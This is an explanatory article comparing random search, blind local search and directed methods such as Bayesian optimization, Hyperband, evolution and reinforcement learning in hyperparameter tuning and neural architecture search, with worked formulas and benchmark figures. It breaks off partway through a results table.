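# How much directed design outperforms blind local search in machine learning research

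## Blind search, directed search and how the difference is measured

Machine learning research is in large part a search for designs that beat the current ones. Someone training an image classifier must choose its hyperparameters, which are set before training and include the learning rate and the number of layers, and may also change the network's structure or training algorithm. There are far more possible combinations than anyone can train, so progress depends on how the researcher, or a program, picks the next one to try. They can pick at random, make small random changes and keep the ones that help, fit a statistical model to past results, or reason about why a design works. The more directed methods usually need fewer trials, but how many fewer depends heavily on the task, the baseline and the unit of measurement.

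### From random draws to deliberate design

The search space is the set of all candidates (settings, architectures or programs) that a search may propose. Random search draws candidates from it independently, evaluates each and keeps the best. Because no trial influences the next, random search is a convenient baseline for comparison. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) recommended it as the natural one for adaptive methods, which use earlier results to choose later trials.

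Blind local search uses slightly more information. It makes a small random change to a good candidate and keeps the change if the score rises, without modelling why it rose. In hill climbing, the simplest version, the search moves from a candidate to a better neighbour until no neighbour is better. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, copies the better ones and changes the copies at random.

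Directed search chooses the next candidate using a gradient, prior knowledge of what tends to work, or a surrogate model. A surrogate model is a statistical model, fitted to past trials, that predicts the scores of untried candidates with little compute. Directed design is the extreme case, in which a person or an AI reasons about causes and may change the search space itself. For example, an engineer who sees training diverge might add a normalization layer when no candidate in the original space had one.

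Evolutionary search is directed compared with random search, because selection concentrates trials near candidates that have already done well, but it is blind compared with an engineer who reads the training logs. A "tenfold gain from directed search" therefore means little without a named baseline. A reader can multiply a tenfold gain of evolution over random search by a tenfold gain of a designer over evolution only if both experiments used the same task, search space and target score.

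### Three parts of a search

The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) divides automated methods for finding network structures into three parts: a search space, a strategy for proposing candidates from it, and a way of estimating how well each candidate performs. The same division applies to searches over hyperparameters and programs. Improving any of the three parts can raise the final score, so a comparison of search strategies has to hold the search space and the estimation method constant.

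The other two can easily matter more. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019) cites an example from CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification dataset. Within one popular search space, a better training recipe (more epochs, more channels, data augmentation and some regularization) added 3% to test accuracy, while choosing the best architecture added less than 1%. A team that introduced a new search algorithm and a new training recipe together could report record accuracy even if the algorithm were no better than earlier ones.

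Lindauer and Hutter also recommend two random baselines. Random sampling draws one candidate and returns it untested, so its expected score is the average score across the search space. Random search evaluates many candidates and returns the best. If random sampling scores close to a sophisticated method, most of that method's performance comes from the design of the search space.

The three parts cannot always be separated cleanly. A later survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), points out that one-shot methods inherently couple the search strategy with the performance estimate. Directed design can also mix the strategy with the search space, because the designer may change the space partway through. An experimenter would then have to run random search in the new space as well to tell whether the insight lay in the new space or in the choices made within it.

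Measured scores contain evaluation noise, which is variation due to chance rather than the candidate's quality. Any search that keeps the candidate with the highest measured score therefore selects partly for luck, and the more candidates it tries, the more that score tends to overstate the candidate's quality.

### What random search achieves by itself

Let *p* be the density of good solutions, the share of candidates in the search space that are good enough. One random draw misses with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent draws all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

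1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

O'Reilly's *Hyperparameter Tuning*, a practitioner's guide, uses this formula to derive the well-known rule of thumb that 60 random trials have about a 95% chance of including a candidate from the best 5% of the space (*p* = 0.05, *n* = 60). *Streamlining Software Reviews* (2024), which credits the formula to Hamlet, sets *p* to 1/17 and calculates that 49 trials give the same chance.

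The rule is about a candidate's rank, not its score. Being in the top 5% guarantees a near-optimal score only if at least 5% of the points are close to optimal, a condition O'Reilly states explicitly. According to the guide, this should hold for hyperparameters because a good model should not be too sensitive to them.

When the density *p* is small, the formula simplifies to about 0.69/*p* trials for even odds of a hit and about 3/*p* for a 95% chance. If one candidate in ten million is good enough, random search needs about seven million trials for even odds and thirty million for a 95% chance. At one minute per trial, seven million trials take about thirteen years.

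Densities this low arise quickly because the probabilities of meeting independent requirements multiply. Suppose a design works only if each of seven settings falls within the best tenth of its range. The density is then one in ten million, however many other settings exist. If only two settings matter, it is one in a hundred. Bergstra and Bengio found that hyperparameter problems tend to be closer to the easier case, since only a few hyperparameters had much effect on most of their datasets, though which ones mattered varied between datasets. They call this low effective dimensionality, and it largely explains why random search works reasonably well for tuning.

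The hit-rate formula requires a threshold for "good enough". Without one, a natural measure is the expected best score among *n* draws. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of *n* is on average roughly √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations above the mean. This is an upper bound, and it is noticeably too high at practical sample sizes. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a closer approximation, (0.2069 ln ln *n* + 0.942)⁴, for *n* up to a hundred million.

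| Random trials | Expected best (standard deviations above the mean) | √(2 ln *n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 128 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 15,500 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The lookup table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the exact value for 128 draws as 2.59. Most of the gap between the last two columns is a correction term, (ln ln *n* + ln 4π − 2γ)/√(8 ln *n*), where γ ≈ 0.577. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) sets out this term. Subtracting it from √(2 ln *n*) gives 2.64 at 128 draws and 3.98 at 15,500.

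Measurement noise also raises the best score as more candidates are tested. If 128 candidates are equally good and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, the top scorer will appear about half a percentage point better than it is.

### Three measures of gain

Researchers report the advantage of one search method over another in three main ways. The difference in final score is the gap between the best candidates that the two methods find with the same budget. The sample-efficiency factor is the number of trials random search needs to match the other method's score, divided by the number that method needs. The ratio of success rates compares the share of each method's runs that reach some threshold within a fixed budget.

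A graph of the best score so far against the number of trials shows two measures of the difference between search methods. The vertical gap between two curves is the difference in score. The horizontal gap, read as a ratio, is the sample-efficiency factor, which is how many times more trials one method needs to reach the same score. Bergstra and Bengio drew such curves for random search by regrouping independent trials, so that 256 trials also served as 32 experiments of eight trials each. The curve for random search flattens as trials accumulate, and where it is flat, a small vertical gap corresponds to a very large horizontal one.

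By the figures in the table above, a method that matches 15,500 random trials with only 128 of its own has a sample-efficiency factor of about 120 and scores 1.4 standard deviations higher than the best of 128 random trials. If the candidates' accuracies have a standard deviation of half a percentage point, that lead is 0.7 points of accuracy. The same result could then be described as "more than a hundred times as efficient" or "0.7 points better", which is useful to remember when reading results from contests such as the 2020 black-box optimization challenge.

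Directed methods can save many trials, however, when the target score is rare. About one draw in 32,000 from a normal distribution exceeds four standard deviations, one in 3.5 million exceeds five, and one in a billion exceeds six. Random search therefore needs about 110 times as many draws to exceed five standard deviations as to exceed four, and nearly 300 times as many to exceed six as to exceed five. But real scores have ceilings (no classifier exceeds 100% accuracy), and near a ceiling even an enormous gain in sample efficiency may produce almost no improvement that a user would notice.

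One recent experiment provides all three measures from the same runs. *Where World Models Break* (2026) tests ways to find natural inputs on which world models fail. World models are networks that predict how an environment will develop. The paper compares random search, a surrogate-model method named GP-UCB and a new method, BasinLens, on 12,016 candidate inputs with 64 trials per run. A failure score of at least 1.60 counted as a discovery. Random search made a discovery in 10.9% of runs, GP-UCB in 40.6% and BasinLens in 54.7%. BasinLens's success rate was five times that of random search, and its mean best score was 4% higher, at 1.572 against 1.512.

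By the hit-rate formula, a 10.9% chance of success in 64 draws implies that about one candidate in 550 passes the threshold. At that rate, random search would need about 440 trials to succeed as often as BasinLens did with 64, or about seven times as many.

These figures also depend on the choice of threshold. Averaged over sixteen thresholds between 1.50 and 1.65, the discovery rate was 25.5% for random search and 57.2% for BasinLens, which lowers the ratio from five to a little over two. The evidence that BasinLens beat GP-UCB depends on the measure as well. The difference between them falls short of conventional statistical significance at the single threshold of 1.60 (p = 0.061) but is clear on mean best score (p = 0.0027).

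The ratio between two methods' success rates also shrinks as the number of trials grows. Suppose random search succeeds once in a thousand trials and a directed method once in a hundred. After ten trials, the directed method is 9.6 times as likely to have succeeded at least once. After a hundred trials the ratio is 6.7. After a thousand it is 1.6, because both methods will usually have succeeded by then. The directed method still needs only a tenth as many trials to reach a given chance of success.

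The sample-efficiency factor is also incomplete, because it counts trials but not the computation used to choose them. O'Reilly notes that surrogate methods must compute where to sample next and work mostly in sequence, whereas random search can run all its trials at once on enough machines. A method that needs a tenth of the trials may therefore still finish later.

### Steps in many dimensions

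Random search needs many trials when good solutions are rare. Blind local search avoids some of those trials by starting from a candidate that already works, but it still has to find a direction that improves the candidate, and in a space with many dimensions most directions barely help.

Suppose a design has *n* adjustable numbers, all on comparable scales, and its score rises fastest in one particular direction. A step of length one aimed in that direction advances by one. A random step of the same length can be split into *n* perpendicular components, one of them along the useful direction. Their squares add up to one, so by symmetry each squared component averages 1/*n*, and the useful component has a typical size of 1/√*n*. With 10,000 dimensions, the random step covers about a hundredth of the distance, and half the time it goes backwards. If the search discards the backward steps,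 its average progress per trial is about 0.4/√*n*, or 0.004 in this case, so it needs roughly 250 trials to match one aimed step.

This estimate assumes that small changes to many settings at once take no more effort and carry no more risk than one larger change, which is often false. If one of *n* components is at fault, a blind search that changes one component at a time picks the right one with probability 1/*n*. A designer who can see which component failed can change it directly. Blind search is at less of a disadvantage when most settings don't affect the score, because random changes to those settings do no harm and only the settings that matter count towards *n*.

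A search that uses only scores can estimate the slope for each of *n* settings by nudging them one at a time, which takes about *n* evaluations. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train ordinary neural networks, works backwards through the calculation and obtains all *n* slopes with little more computation than one evaluation. Researchers can therefore train millions of weights by following the gradient. A choice between two kinds of layer, or an edit to a program, has no such slope, so the direction of search has to come from a surrogate model or from reasoning.

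### The no-free-lunch theorem

A well-known result seems to rule out any general advantage of directed search. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search algorithms perform equally well when one averages over every possible problem. Let *f* be a problem, that is, an assignment of a score to each candidate in a finite search space. Let *d* be the sequence of scores that an algorithm *a* observes in *m* distinct trials. Then for any two algorithms

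Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

where the sum runs over all possible *f*. Random search is one of the algorithms, so whatever a method gains over it on some problems, it loses on the rest.

A small example shows why. If there are four candidates and each is either good or bad, there are sixteen possible problems. Suppose a search tests candidate A and finds it good. Eight problems remain, and candidate B is good in four of them. The result for A therefore carries no information about B, and no rule for choosing the next trial can do better than chance. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the average number of trials to a first hit in this setting as (*N* + 1)/(*k* + 1), where *N* is the number of candidates and *k* is the number of good ones. With one good candidate among ten million, any algorithm would need about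 five million trials on average.

The theorem depends on averaging over all problems, most of which are patternless assignments of scores that no researcher will ever meet. Igel and Toussaint describe a sharper version, in which all algorithms perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that for every problem in the set, the set also contains every reshuffling of the same scores among the candidates. A modest regularity breaks this condition. If neighbouring candidates never differ in score by the full range between best and worst, the set excludes some reshufflings and one algorithm can outperform another.

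Experts disagree about how much the No Free Lunch theorems should worry practitioners. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, treats the uniform average over problems as a mathematical tool, not a belief about the world. He argues that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems it is used on, so showing that real problems are not uniformly distributed does not justify any particular algorithm. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, counters that generic methods such as evolutionary search are already specialised to problems with ordinary structure, where good candidates help locate better ones, and that these are the problems people care about. Both positions allow hill climbing to beat random search on neural network design, but Wolpert's requires evidence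 that the algorithm suits this class of problems, such as a controlled comparison on real tasks.

The theorem compares black-box algorithms, which receive only scores, on a fixed search space, and it counts trials rather than computing time. A designer who uses a gradient, an error message or a theory of why training failed has information that a black-box algorithm lacks, and one who adds a new type of component is no longer searching the fixed space. The theorem therefore does not limit how much directed design can gain. But a designer with a mistaken theory of why training failed may spend every trial in the wrong region and do worse than random draws.

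## Hyperparameter tuning: Bayesian optimization against random search

Around 2010, most researchers tuned their models by hand, by grid search, or both. A grid search tries every combination of a few values for each hyperparameter. It usually wastes more trials than drawing settings at random, even though it looks more methodical.

### Why random trials beat a grid

Suppose a researcher can run nine trials to set a learning rate and a weight penalty, and only the learning rate affects the score. A three-by-three grid tests only three learning rates, each three times, while nine random draws test nine different ones. Each additional setting that turns out not to matter multiplies the size of the grid but does not reduce how well random search covers the important settings.

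Bergstra and Bengio measured the difference on eight small image-classification tasks, using a simple neural network with seven hyperparameters. Eight random trials matched or beat earlier grid searches that had used about 100 trials on average. They enlarged the search space to nine hyperparameters by adding ways of preprocessing the images. Many of the new options worsened the results, so random search needed 32 trials to beat the grids consistently, but with 64 or more it found better models than it had in the smaller space. A grid covering only four levels of one new option would have needed about 500 trials.

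On each task, between one and four of the seven original hyperparameters mattered, always including the learning rate. Two random trials were often enough for a reasonable result when only one or two hyperparameters mattered, but random search consistently needed at least eight when three or four did. On the easiest task, experiments of four or eight trials often did as well as much larger ones, so a more sophisticated method could improve on random search very little, if at all.

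The same paper compares random search with earlier researchers' tuning of deep belief networks, an older type of neural network. Those researchers had carefully combined manual and grid search. Purely random search over the same 32 hyperparameters did equally well on four of seven data sets and better on one. But in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2011), Bergstra had reported that random search was unreliable for training these networks, and that two methods that learned from earlier trials found significantly better settings than any previously published.

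A recent result makes the link between the number of important settings and the difficulty of the search more precise. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, start from the observation that the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is shaped roughly like a bowl around the best settings. The settings whose loss is within ε of the best possible fill an ellipsoid, and the chance that a random draw lands inside it is proportional to

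ε^(γ/2),

where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. The number of random trials needed for a hit is inversely proportional to this chance, so after *k* trials the typical remaining distance from the best loss is proportional to *k*^(−2/γ), if one ignores evaluation noise. With two effective hyperparameters, doubling the number of trials halves the distance. With eight, doubling reduces it by only 16%.

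To test the theory, Lourie and colleagues ran 1,024 random trials on each of three tasks: training a small language model with 33 million parameters, adapting an existing language model to a classification task, and training an image classifier. A version of the formula that allows for noise closely fitted the results of all three. The simple bowl shape applied to between 34% and 57% of random configurations. Retraining the image classifier with identical settings gave error rates with a standard deviation of about 0.12 percentage points, so a single trial cannot reliably separate settings that differ by less than that.

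### One round of Bayesian optimization

If the score varies smoothly with the settings, past trials can help predict the scores of untried settings. Bayesian optimization fits a surrogate model to those trials, which predicts scores and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings have similar scores. Its uncertainty is small near settings already tried and grows with distance from them.

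A round begins by fitting the surrogate to all the trials so far. For an untried setting *x*, the surrogate gives a mean prediction μ and a standard deviation σ. The optimizer then has to weigh settings with good predictions against settings it knows little about. A common rule is expected improvement, the average amount by which a trial would beat the best score so far, *f*⁺, counting any failure to beat it as zero:

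EI(*x*) = (μ − *f*⁺) Φ(*z*) + σ φ(*z*), with *z* = (μ − *f*⁺)/σ.

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and φ(*z*) is the height of the normal curve at *z*.

Suppose the best accuracy so far is 90%. The surrogate predicts 90.5% for setting A, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and 89.5% for setting B, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The expected improvement is 0.50 points for A and 0.57 for B. The optimizer therefore tries B, which probably won't beat 90% but could beat it by much more than A could.

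The optimizer trains a model with setting B, adds the result to its data and refits the surrogate. If B reaches only 88%, the surrogate's predictions for similar settings become lower and less uncertain, so the optimizer will probably try A next. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

Other versions replace the Gaussian process. SMAC uses a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) models where the good and bad trials lie, and favours settings more typical of the good ones.

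Bayesian optimization has drawbacks. The first ten to twenty trials are close to random because the surrogate model has little data to fit, as Jamieson and Talwalkar (2026) point out in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, a retrospective talk on their earlier work. A Gaussian process also needs an assumption about how smooth the scores are, which nobody knows in advance. Finding the setting with the highest expected improvement is itself a difficult optimization problem, though it takes much less computation than training a network at every point.

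### The 2020 black-box optimization challenge

The largest direct test of these methods was a contest at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2020. Sixty-five teams submitted optimizers, and the organizers based the final ranking on 60 hidden problems. Each problem was to tune a small standard model on a real data set. An optimizer proposed eight settings in each of 16 rounds, so it had 128 trials but could learn from new results only 15 times before its last proposals.

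The organizers scored all problems on a common scale, where 0 is the expected result of a single random guess and 100 is the best known optimum. *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (2021), the organizers' analysis, reports that random search scored 75.8 and the winner 93.5. The winner therefore closed about three quarters of the gap between random search and the best known optimum.

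The gap looks much larger when measured by sample efficiency, since random search would have needed 121 times as many trials to match the winner. The table includes several existing methods for comparison. TuRBO is a form of Bayesian optimization that concentrates on promising regions and resizes them during the search. Hyperopt is a software package that uses TPE. The (1+1) evolutionary method is blind local search with a single candidate. CMA-ES draws candidates from a distribution around its current best guess, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards those that did well.

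| Method | Sample-efficiency factor | Random trials needed to match its 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 121 | about 15,500 |
| TuRBO | 21.5 | about 2,750 |
| Hyperopt | 3.7 | about 470 |
| (1+1) evolutionary method | 2.25 | about 290 |
| CMA-ES | 1.7 | about 220 |
| Random search | 1 | 128 |

Blind local search did barely better than random search here, while the best surrogate methods did much better than both. CMA-ES is less blind than the (1+1) method, since it learns which directions have been productive, but it did slightly worse. It probably had too few rounds to learn, since it normally runs for many more than 16. The format also put the (1+1) method at a disadvantage, because it works best when it can respond to every result before making the next change.

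Random search needs about 54 times as many trials (121 divided by 2.25) to reach the winner's score as to reach that of the (1+1) method. This ratio is only a rough comparison of the winner's efficiency with that of blind local search, because both factors count random trials rather than trials of the (1+1) method. The (1+1) method might need far fewer than 54 times its budget to catch up with the winner if it kept improving steadily, or it might never catch up if it became stuck at a setting that no small change improves.

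Small differences in score near the top of the scale also change the factors greatly. The winner's figures imply that random search is 24.2 points short of the optimum at 128 trials and 6.5 points short at about 15,500. If the shortfall shrinks as a power of the number of trials, as the theory of Lourie and colleagues predicts for a single problem, an optimizer that scored 92.5 instead of 93.5 would have a factor of about 72 instead of 121.

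The organizers' analysis gives medians as well as means, and the two can rank optimizers differently. An optimizer that scored 98 in nine runs and 50 in a tenth would have a mean of 93.2 and a median of 98. A rival that scored 94 every time would have a higher mean but a lower median. The mean is more useful to someone who will tune many models and wants to avoid very poor results, while the median describes a typical run.

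Points on this scale also do not translate directly into accuracy. If one random guess gives 90% accuracy and the optimum is 92%, the winner's lead of 17.7 points over random search amounts to about a third of a percentage point of accuracy.

The main contest hid the meaning of each parameter from the optimizers. A separate leaderboard gave them the parameter names, so an optimizer could start with values that had worked for the same kind of model before. This advantage is separate from the surrogate's. A person who knows that a learning rate of 0.001 is usually reasonable learned it from other people's trials, which the count of 128 excludes. A large sample-efficiency factor for an optimizer with such knowledge would partly measure how similar the new problems were to the old ones.

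### The double-budget objection

Before the challenge, many researchers doubted that Bayesian optimization was worth the trouble. Benjamin Recht, an optimization researcher, popularized the argument in blog posts that random search with twice the budget does about as well, so someone with spare computers could just run more random trials.

The best-known evidence comes from *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018), which compared two Bayesian methods, SMAC and TPE, with random search on 117 data sets. The search space had 110 hyperparameters, including the choice of classifier and preprocessing and the settings of each. Each search ran for one hour per data set, with 20 repetitions. The comparison also included random search at double speed, to simulate using two machines. SMAC and TPE ranked above ordinary random search on test error, but double-speed random search ranked first.

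The ranks don't show how small the differences were. On nearly all the data sets, the methods' test errors were within half a percentage point of random search's. This is partly why random search could overtake Bayesian optimization with twice the budget. In two further experiments, both on image classification with simpler models, random search at double speed was competitive with the Bayesian methods in one and better in the other.

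In the terms of the 2020 challenge, the objection means that Bayesian optimization has a sample-efficiency factor of about two. That is roughly right for Hyperopt, whose factor was 3.7, and very close for the two evolutionary methods, but far too low for TuRBO and the winner. Under the same power-law assumption as before, random search with 256 trials would have scored about 80, closing less than a quarter of the gap to the winner. The objection was a fair criticism of the methods common around 2016, but it does not hold for the best later methods on problems like those in the challenge.

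The two tests differ in more than the quality of the optimizers. The challenge counted trials, while the Hyperband experiment counted time, including the time spent choosing settings. The 110-dimensional space was also much harder to model, and Li and colleagues note that standard Bayesian methods tend to perform like random search in high dimensions.

The challenge ranked optimizers by their results on the validation set, the data used to compare settings during the search. Li and colleagues also measured error on separate test data, where the Bayesian methods' lead over Hyperband was smaller. They took this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the optimizers had partly found settings that suited the particular validation examples. A factor of 121 on validation scores may therefore overstate the gain on new data.

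### Successive halving and Hyperband

Jamieson and Talwalkar drew a different lesson from the success of double-speed random search. If doubling the number of trials helps that much, reducing the compute each trial needs should help even more. Neural networks train gradually, and a bad setting often gives poor results early, so there is little reason to finish every run.

Successive halving trains many random configurations briefly, discards the worse half, trains the survivors for longer and repeats. Jamieson and Talwalkar illustrate it with a budget of four full training runs. The method first trains 16 configurations for one sixteenth of a full run each. It then continues the best eight to three sixteenths, the best four to seven sixteenths and the best two to fifteen sixteenths. Each stage uses the equivalent of one full run, so the same budget covers four times as many configurations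 as training each one fully.

Cutting configurations that start poorly can remove good ones, because early results can mislead. For example, a low learning rate may make slow progress at first but produce a better network in the end. Cutting late avoids this mistake but saves little computation. The right time to cut depends on how quickly the learning curves separate, which the researcher usually does not know beforehand.

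Hyperband runs successive halving several times with different schedules instead of committing to one. In an example with a maximum of 81 passes through the training data, the most aggressive schedule starts 81 configurations with one pass each, keeps the best third at each stage and trains the last remaining one for all 81 passes. The most cautious schedule trains five configurations for all 81 passes, which is ordinary random search. If early results don't predict final performance, Hyperband wastes only part of its budget.

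Li and colleagues tested Hyperband on three image data sets with a convolutional network. It was more than 20 times as fast as random search on these data sets, and on two of them it was over ten times as fast as standard Bayesian optimization. On the third, the Bayesian methods were competitive with Hyperband, and a version of SMAC with early stopping did better.

The speedup varied widely in other experiments. For one classifier whose training time grew with the square of the amount of data, Hyperband was 70 times as fast as random search. In the first 20 minutes, it evaluated more than 250 configurations on small samples of the data, while the competing methods evaluated three. On a problem with only three hyperparameters, Hyperband was about six times as fast, because random search already covered the space fairly well. On the 117 data sets there was no significant speedup, because many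 of the models trained in seconds and most of the time went to starting them.

Hyperband picks its configurations at random, as random search does, so these gains came only from a better way of estimating their quality. A blind search whose evaluations take little compute can therefore beat a directed search whose evaluations take a lot. The 2020 challenge could not show this because it counted every trial equally for all optimizers, regardless of the compute used.

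BOHB, published in 2018, combines the two improvements by keeping Hyperband's early stopping and using a surrogate to choose which configurations to start. Jamieson had resisted the idea because of the known problems with Bayesian optimization, but acknowledges in the 2026 talk that it works very well in practice.

### Large neural networks

The evidence so far comes mostly from models that take little compute to train. A developer of a large language model cannot run 128 full trials, let alone 15,500. Lourie and colleagues write that extensive search becomes impossible at this scale, and that researchers instead use their understanding of the hyperparameters to design training recipes.

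One such recipe, μTransfer, came from a theoretical analysis of how networks behave as they grow. It rescales quantities such as the learning rate and the initial weights so that their best values stay the same at different sizes. When this works, a researcher can tune a small model and use the same settings for a large one. This is closer to directed design than to Bayesian optimization, because the theory changes the search space so that most of the compute-heavy search is unnecessary.

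In their talk, Jamieson and Talwalkar describe a simpler practice they heard about from people who train language models. Developers train several small models on modest amounts of data, make the best ones larger and train them for longer, then repeat. This resembles successive halving, although Jamieson does not claim to have influenced it. The speakers think deciding how to allocate computation still matters more for these models than choosing hyperparameters cleverly.

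Direct comparisons are beginning to appear for fine-tuning, which adapts an existing language model and takes much less compute than training one from scratch. *Rethinking Bayesian Optimization for Co-Optimizing LLM Training Configurations* (2026) introduces JoBS, a method that searches jointly over the mixture of training data and the configuration of the model. One of its baselines draws 500 random configurations, trains each for 100 steps and uses a learned formula to predict which will end up best. This baseline did not produce good models, which the paper attributes largely to random selection not learning from earlier results. Two other baselines, which searched one part of the configuration with JoBS and drew the other at random, also did poorly. Like the challenge, the paper found that Bayesian optimization outperforms random search, but it gives no sample-efficiency factor to compare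 with 121.

Language models can also choose hyperparameters, since their training data includes a great deal of text about which settings usually work. How much this knowledge helps is disputed. *A Language-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Efficient LoRA Hyperparameter Search* (2026) tunes LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small number of added weights. Its method combines a language model's knowledge with Bayesian optimization, and it consistently found better settings than LLAMBO, an earlier system that uses a language model for every part of the optimization. The paper concludes that prior knowledge alone is not enough.

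*When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) is more sceptical of language-model optimizers. In an equal-budget comparison on tabular data, it attributes their head start to the sensible default configuration they start from. It recommends giving a classical optimizer the same default and saving the cost of the language model.

Starting from a good default does not explain every such lead. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), a language-model tuner and TPE started from the same configuration and searched the same space of settings for training a small language model. The tuner reached a loss of 0.9780 on its tenth trial, while TPE's best in 30 trials was 0.9808. The difference is about 0.3%, and the test covered only one training setup and had no random-search baseline.

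## Architecture search with full training: evolution, reinforcement learning and random search

Neural architecture search varies the structure of a network, which hyperparameter tuning usually leaves fixed. The structure includes which operations the network applies to its data, in what order, and how their outputs connect. In 2017 and 2018, researchers at Google trained hundreds of thousands of networks from scratch to compare ways of choosing the next candidate. Evolution and reinforcement learning both beat random search, but by small margins. Later experiments suggest that the margins were small largely because people had already made most of the important decisions.

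### The NASNet search space

The Google experiments used the NASNet search space, introduced in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017). Its candidates are convolutional networks, which process an image with small filters that slide across it. The best human-designed networks of this kind often repeat one block of layers many times. Zoph and colleagues likewise fixed the network as a stack of repeated blocks, called cells, and left only the inside of the cells to the search.

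The search designs two types of cell. A normal cell preserves the height and width of the image data, and a reduction cell halves them. Cells of the same type share one structure throughout the stack, but each learns its own weights.

A cell takes the outputs of the two cells before it and builds five new intermediate results. For each of these, the search chooses two existing results, an operation to apply to each, and whether to add or concatenate the two outputs. That makes five choices for each of five results in each of two cells, so a candidate is a list of 50 choices. The 2023 survey *Neural Architecture Search* puts the number of different networks at 10³⁵.

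People had still made many of the design decisions before the search began. Zoph and colleagues picked the 13 available operations because they were common in published networks. They also set by hand the order of the cells, the number of repeats, the number of filters and a rule that doubles the filters whenever the resolution halves. A search in this space can't add a new operation or replace the stack of cells with another structure, so even a randomly drawn network combines operations and an arrangement already known to work.

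### Reinforcement learning against random search

Zoph and colleagues searched the space with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour to earn more reward. A small neural network, the controller, makes the 50 choices one at a time by sampling from probabilities. The search algorithm trains the resulting image classifier and uses its accuracy on held-out images as the reward. It then shifts the controller's probabilities towards the choices that led to accurate classifiers. This makes the search directed, whereas random search gives every option the same probability throughout.

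A search took four days on 500 GPUs. For the same number of networks sampled, the best network from reinforcement learning was just over one percentage point more accurate on CIFAR-10 than the best from random search. The average accuracy of the top five and top 25 networks was also higher with reinforcement learning, so its advantage did not depend on one lucky network.

These accuracies come from only 20 epochs, or passes through the training data, so the gap may differ after full training. Zoph and colleagues noted that the gap was smaller than in an earlier experiment that searched for entire networks, and gave the well-constructed search space as one reason random search did reasonably well.

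The best network, NASNet-A, reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset. This was 1.2 points above the best published human design. The search combined parts that people had taken from existing designs, and the result improved on those designs.

### Aging evolution

The following year, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, added evolution to the comparison. Their algorithm, aging evolution, works as follows:

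1. Train 100 networks with random cells. These form the population.
2. Draw 25 networks from the population at random and take the most accurate as the parent.
3. Copy the parent's structure and make one random change, which either replaces an operation or reconnects an input. Occasionally, leave the copy unchanged.
4. Train the copy from scratch, measure its accuracy and add it to the population.
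5. Remove the oldest network, however accurate it is, and return to step 2.

Earlier versions of this algorithm removed the worst network in the sample instead of the oldest. Real and colleagues suspected that this made those versions vulnerable to evaluation noise, because a mediocre structure that happened to train well once could stay in the population for the whole run and produce many descendants. With aging, which removes the oldest network, a structure lasts only if copies of it keep doing well when retrained. They tested this explanation in a toy search space whose only difficulty was noise, and aging helped there too.

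Aging evolution is a form of blind local search, and Real and colleagues describe evolution as simply "random search plus selection".

Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each with the same training code. Beforehand, they tried five configurations of evolution and eight learning rates for the reinforcement learning controller. Each run trained 20,000 small networks for 25 epochs, which took 450 GPUs about seven days. That is about 3,150 GPU-days per run, or about 130 GPU-years for all fifteen runs.

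Evolution improved fastest at first, but reinforcement learning had caught up by the end, and both finished ahead of random search. Real and colleagues then enlarged the best networks and trained them fully. The evolved networks were still more accurate than those from random search, and they were about as accurate as those from reinforcement learning while taking less computation to run.

So the learned controller reached no higher final accuracy than random changes followed by selection. Evolution probably led early because it can build on a good network as soon as it finds one, while the controller needs many rewards before its probabilities shift much. By a rough reading of the curves, evolution reached half the maximum accuracy in about half the time the controller took. Real and colleagues declined to give a more exact ratio because it depends strongly on the target accuracy.

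The evolved networks also contained a pattern that a designer could use. Their cells fed more intermediate results directly into the output than random cells do, by three standard deviations. Real and colleagues then varied this number and confirmed that accuracy rises with it. The designers of ResNeXt, an earlier network, had already found this without evolution.

### A stronger random baseline

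*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) argued that published comparisons had exaggerated the lead of new methods over random search because they gave random search very few trials. The random-search baseline for ENAS, a reinforcement-learning method, consisted of a single trained architecture. The baseline for DARTS, which chooses operations by following a gradient, consisted of eight on one task and 24 on the other.

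Li and Talwalkar instead ran random search with early stopping in the DARTS search space, which also consists of cells in a fixed stack. Early stopping let them try over 700 architectures on CIFAR-10 in nine GPU-days and over 300 on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, in two. The Penn Treebank score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next word, so lower is better.

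| Method | CIFAR-10 test error | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS, as published | 2.89% | 56.3 |
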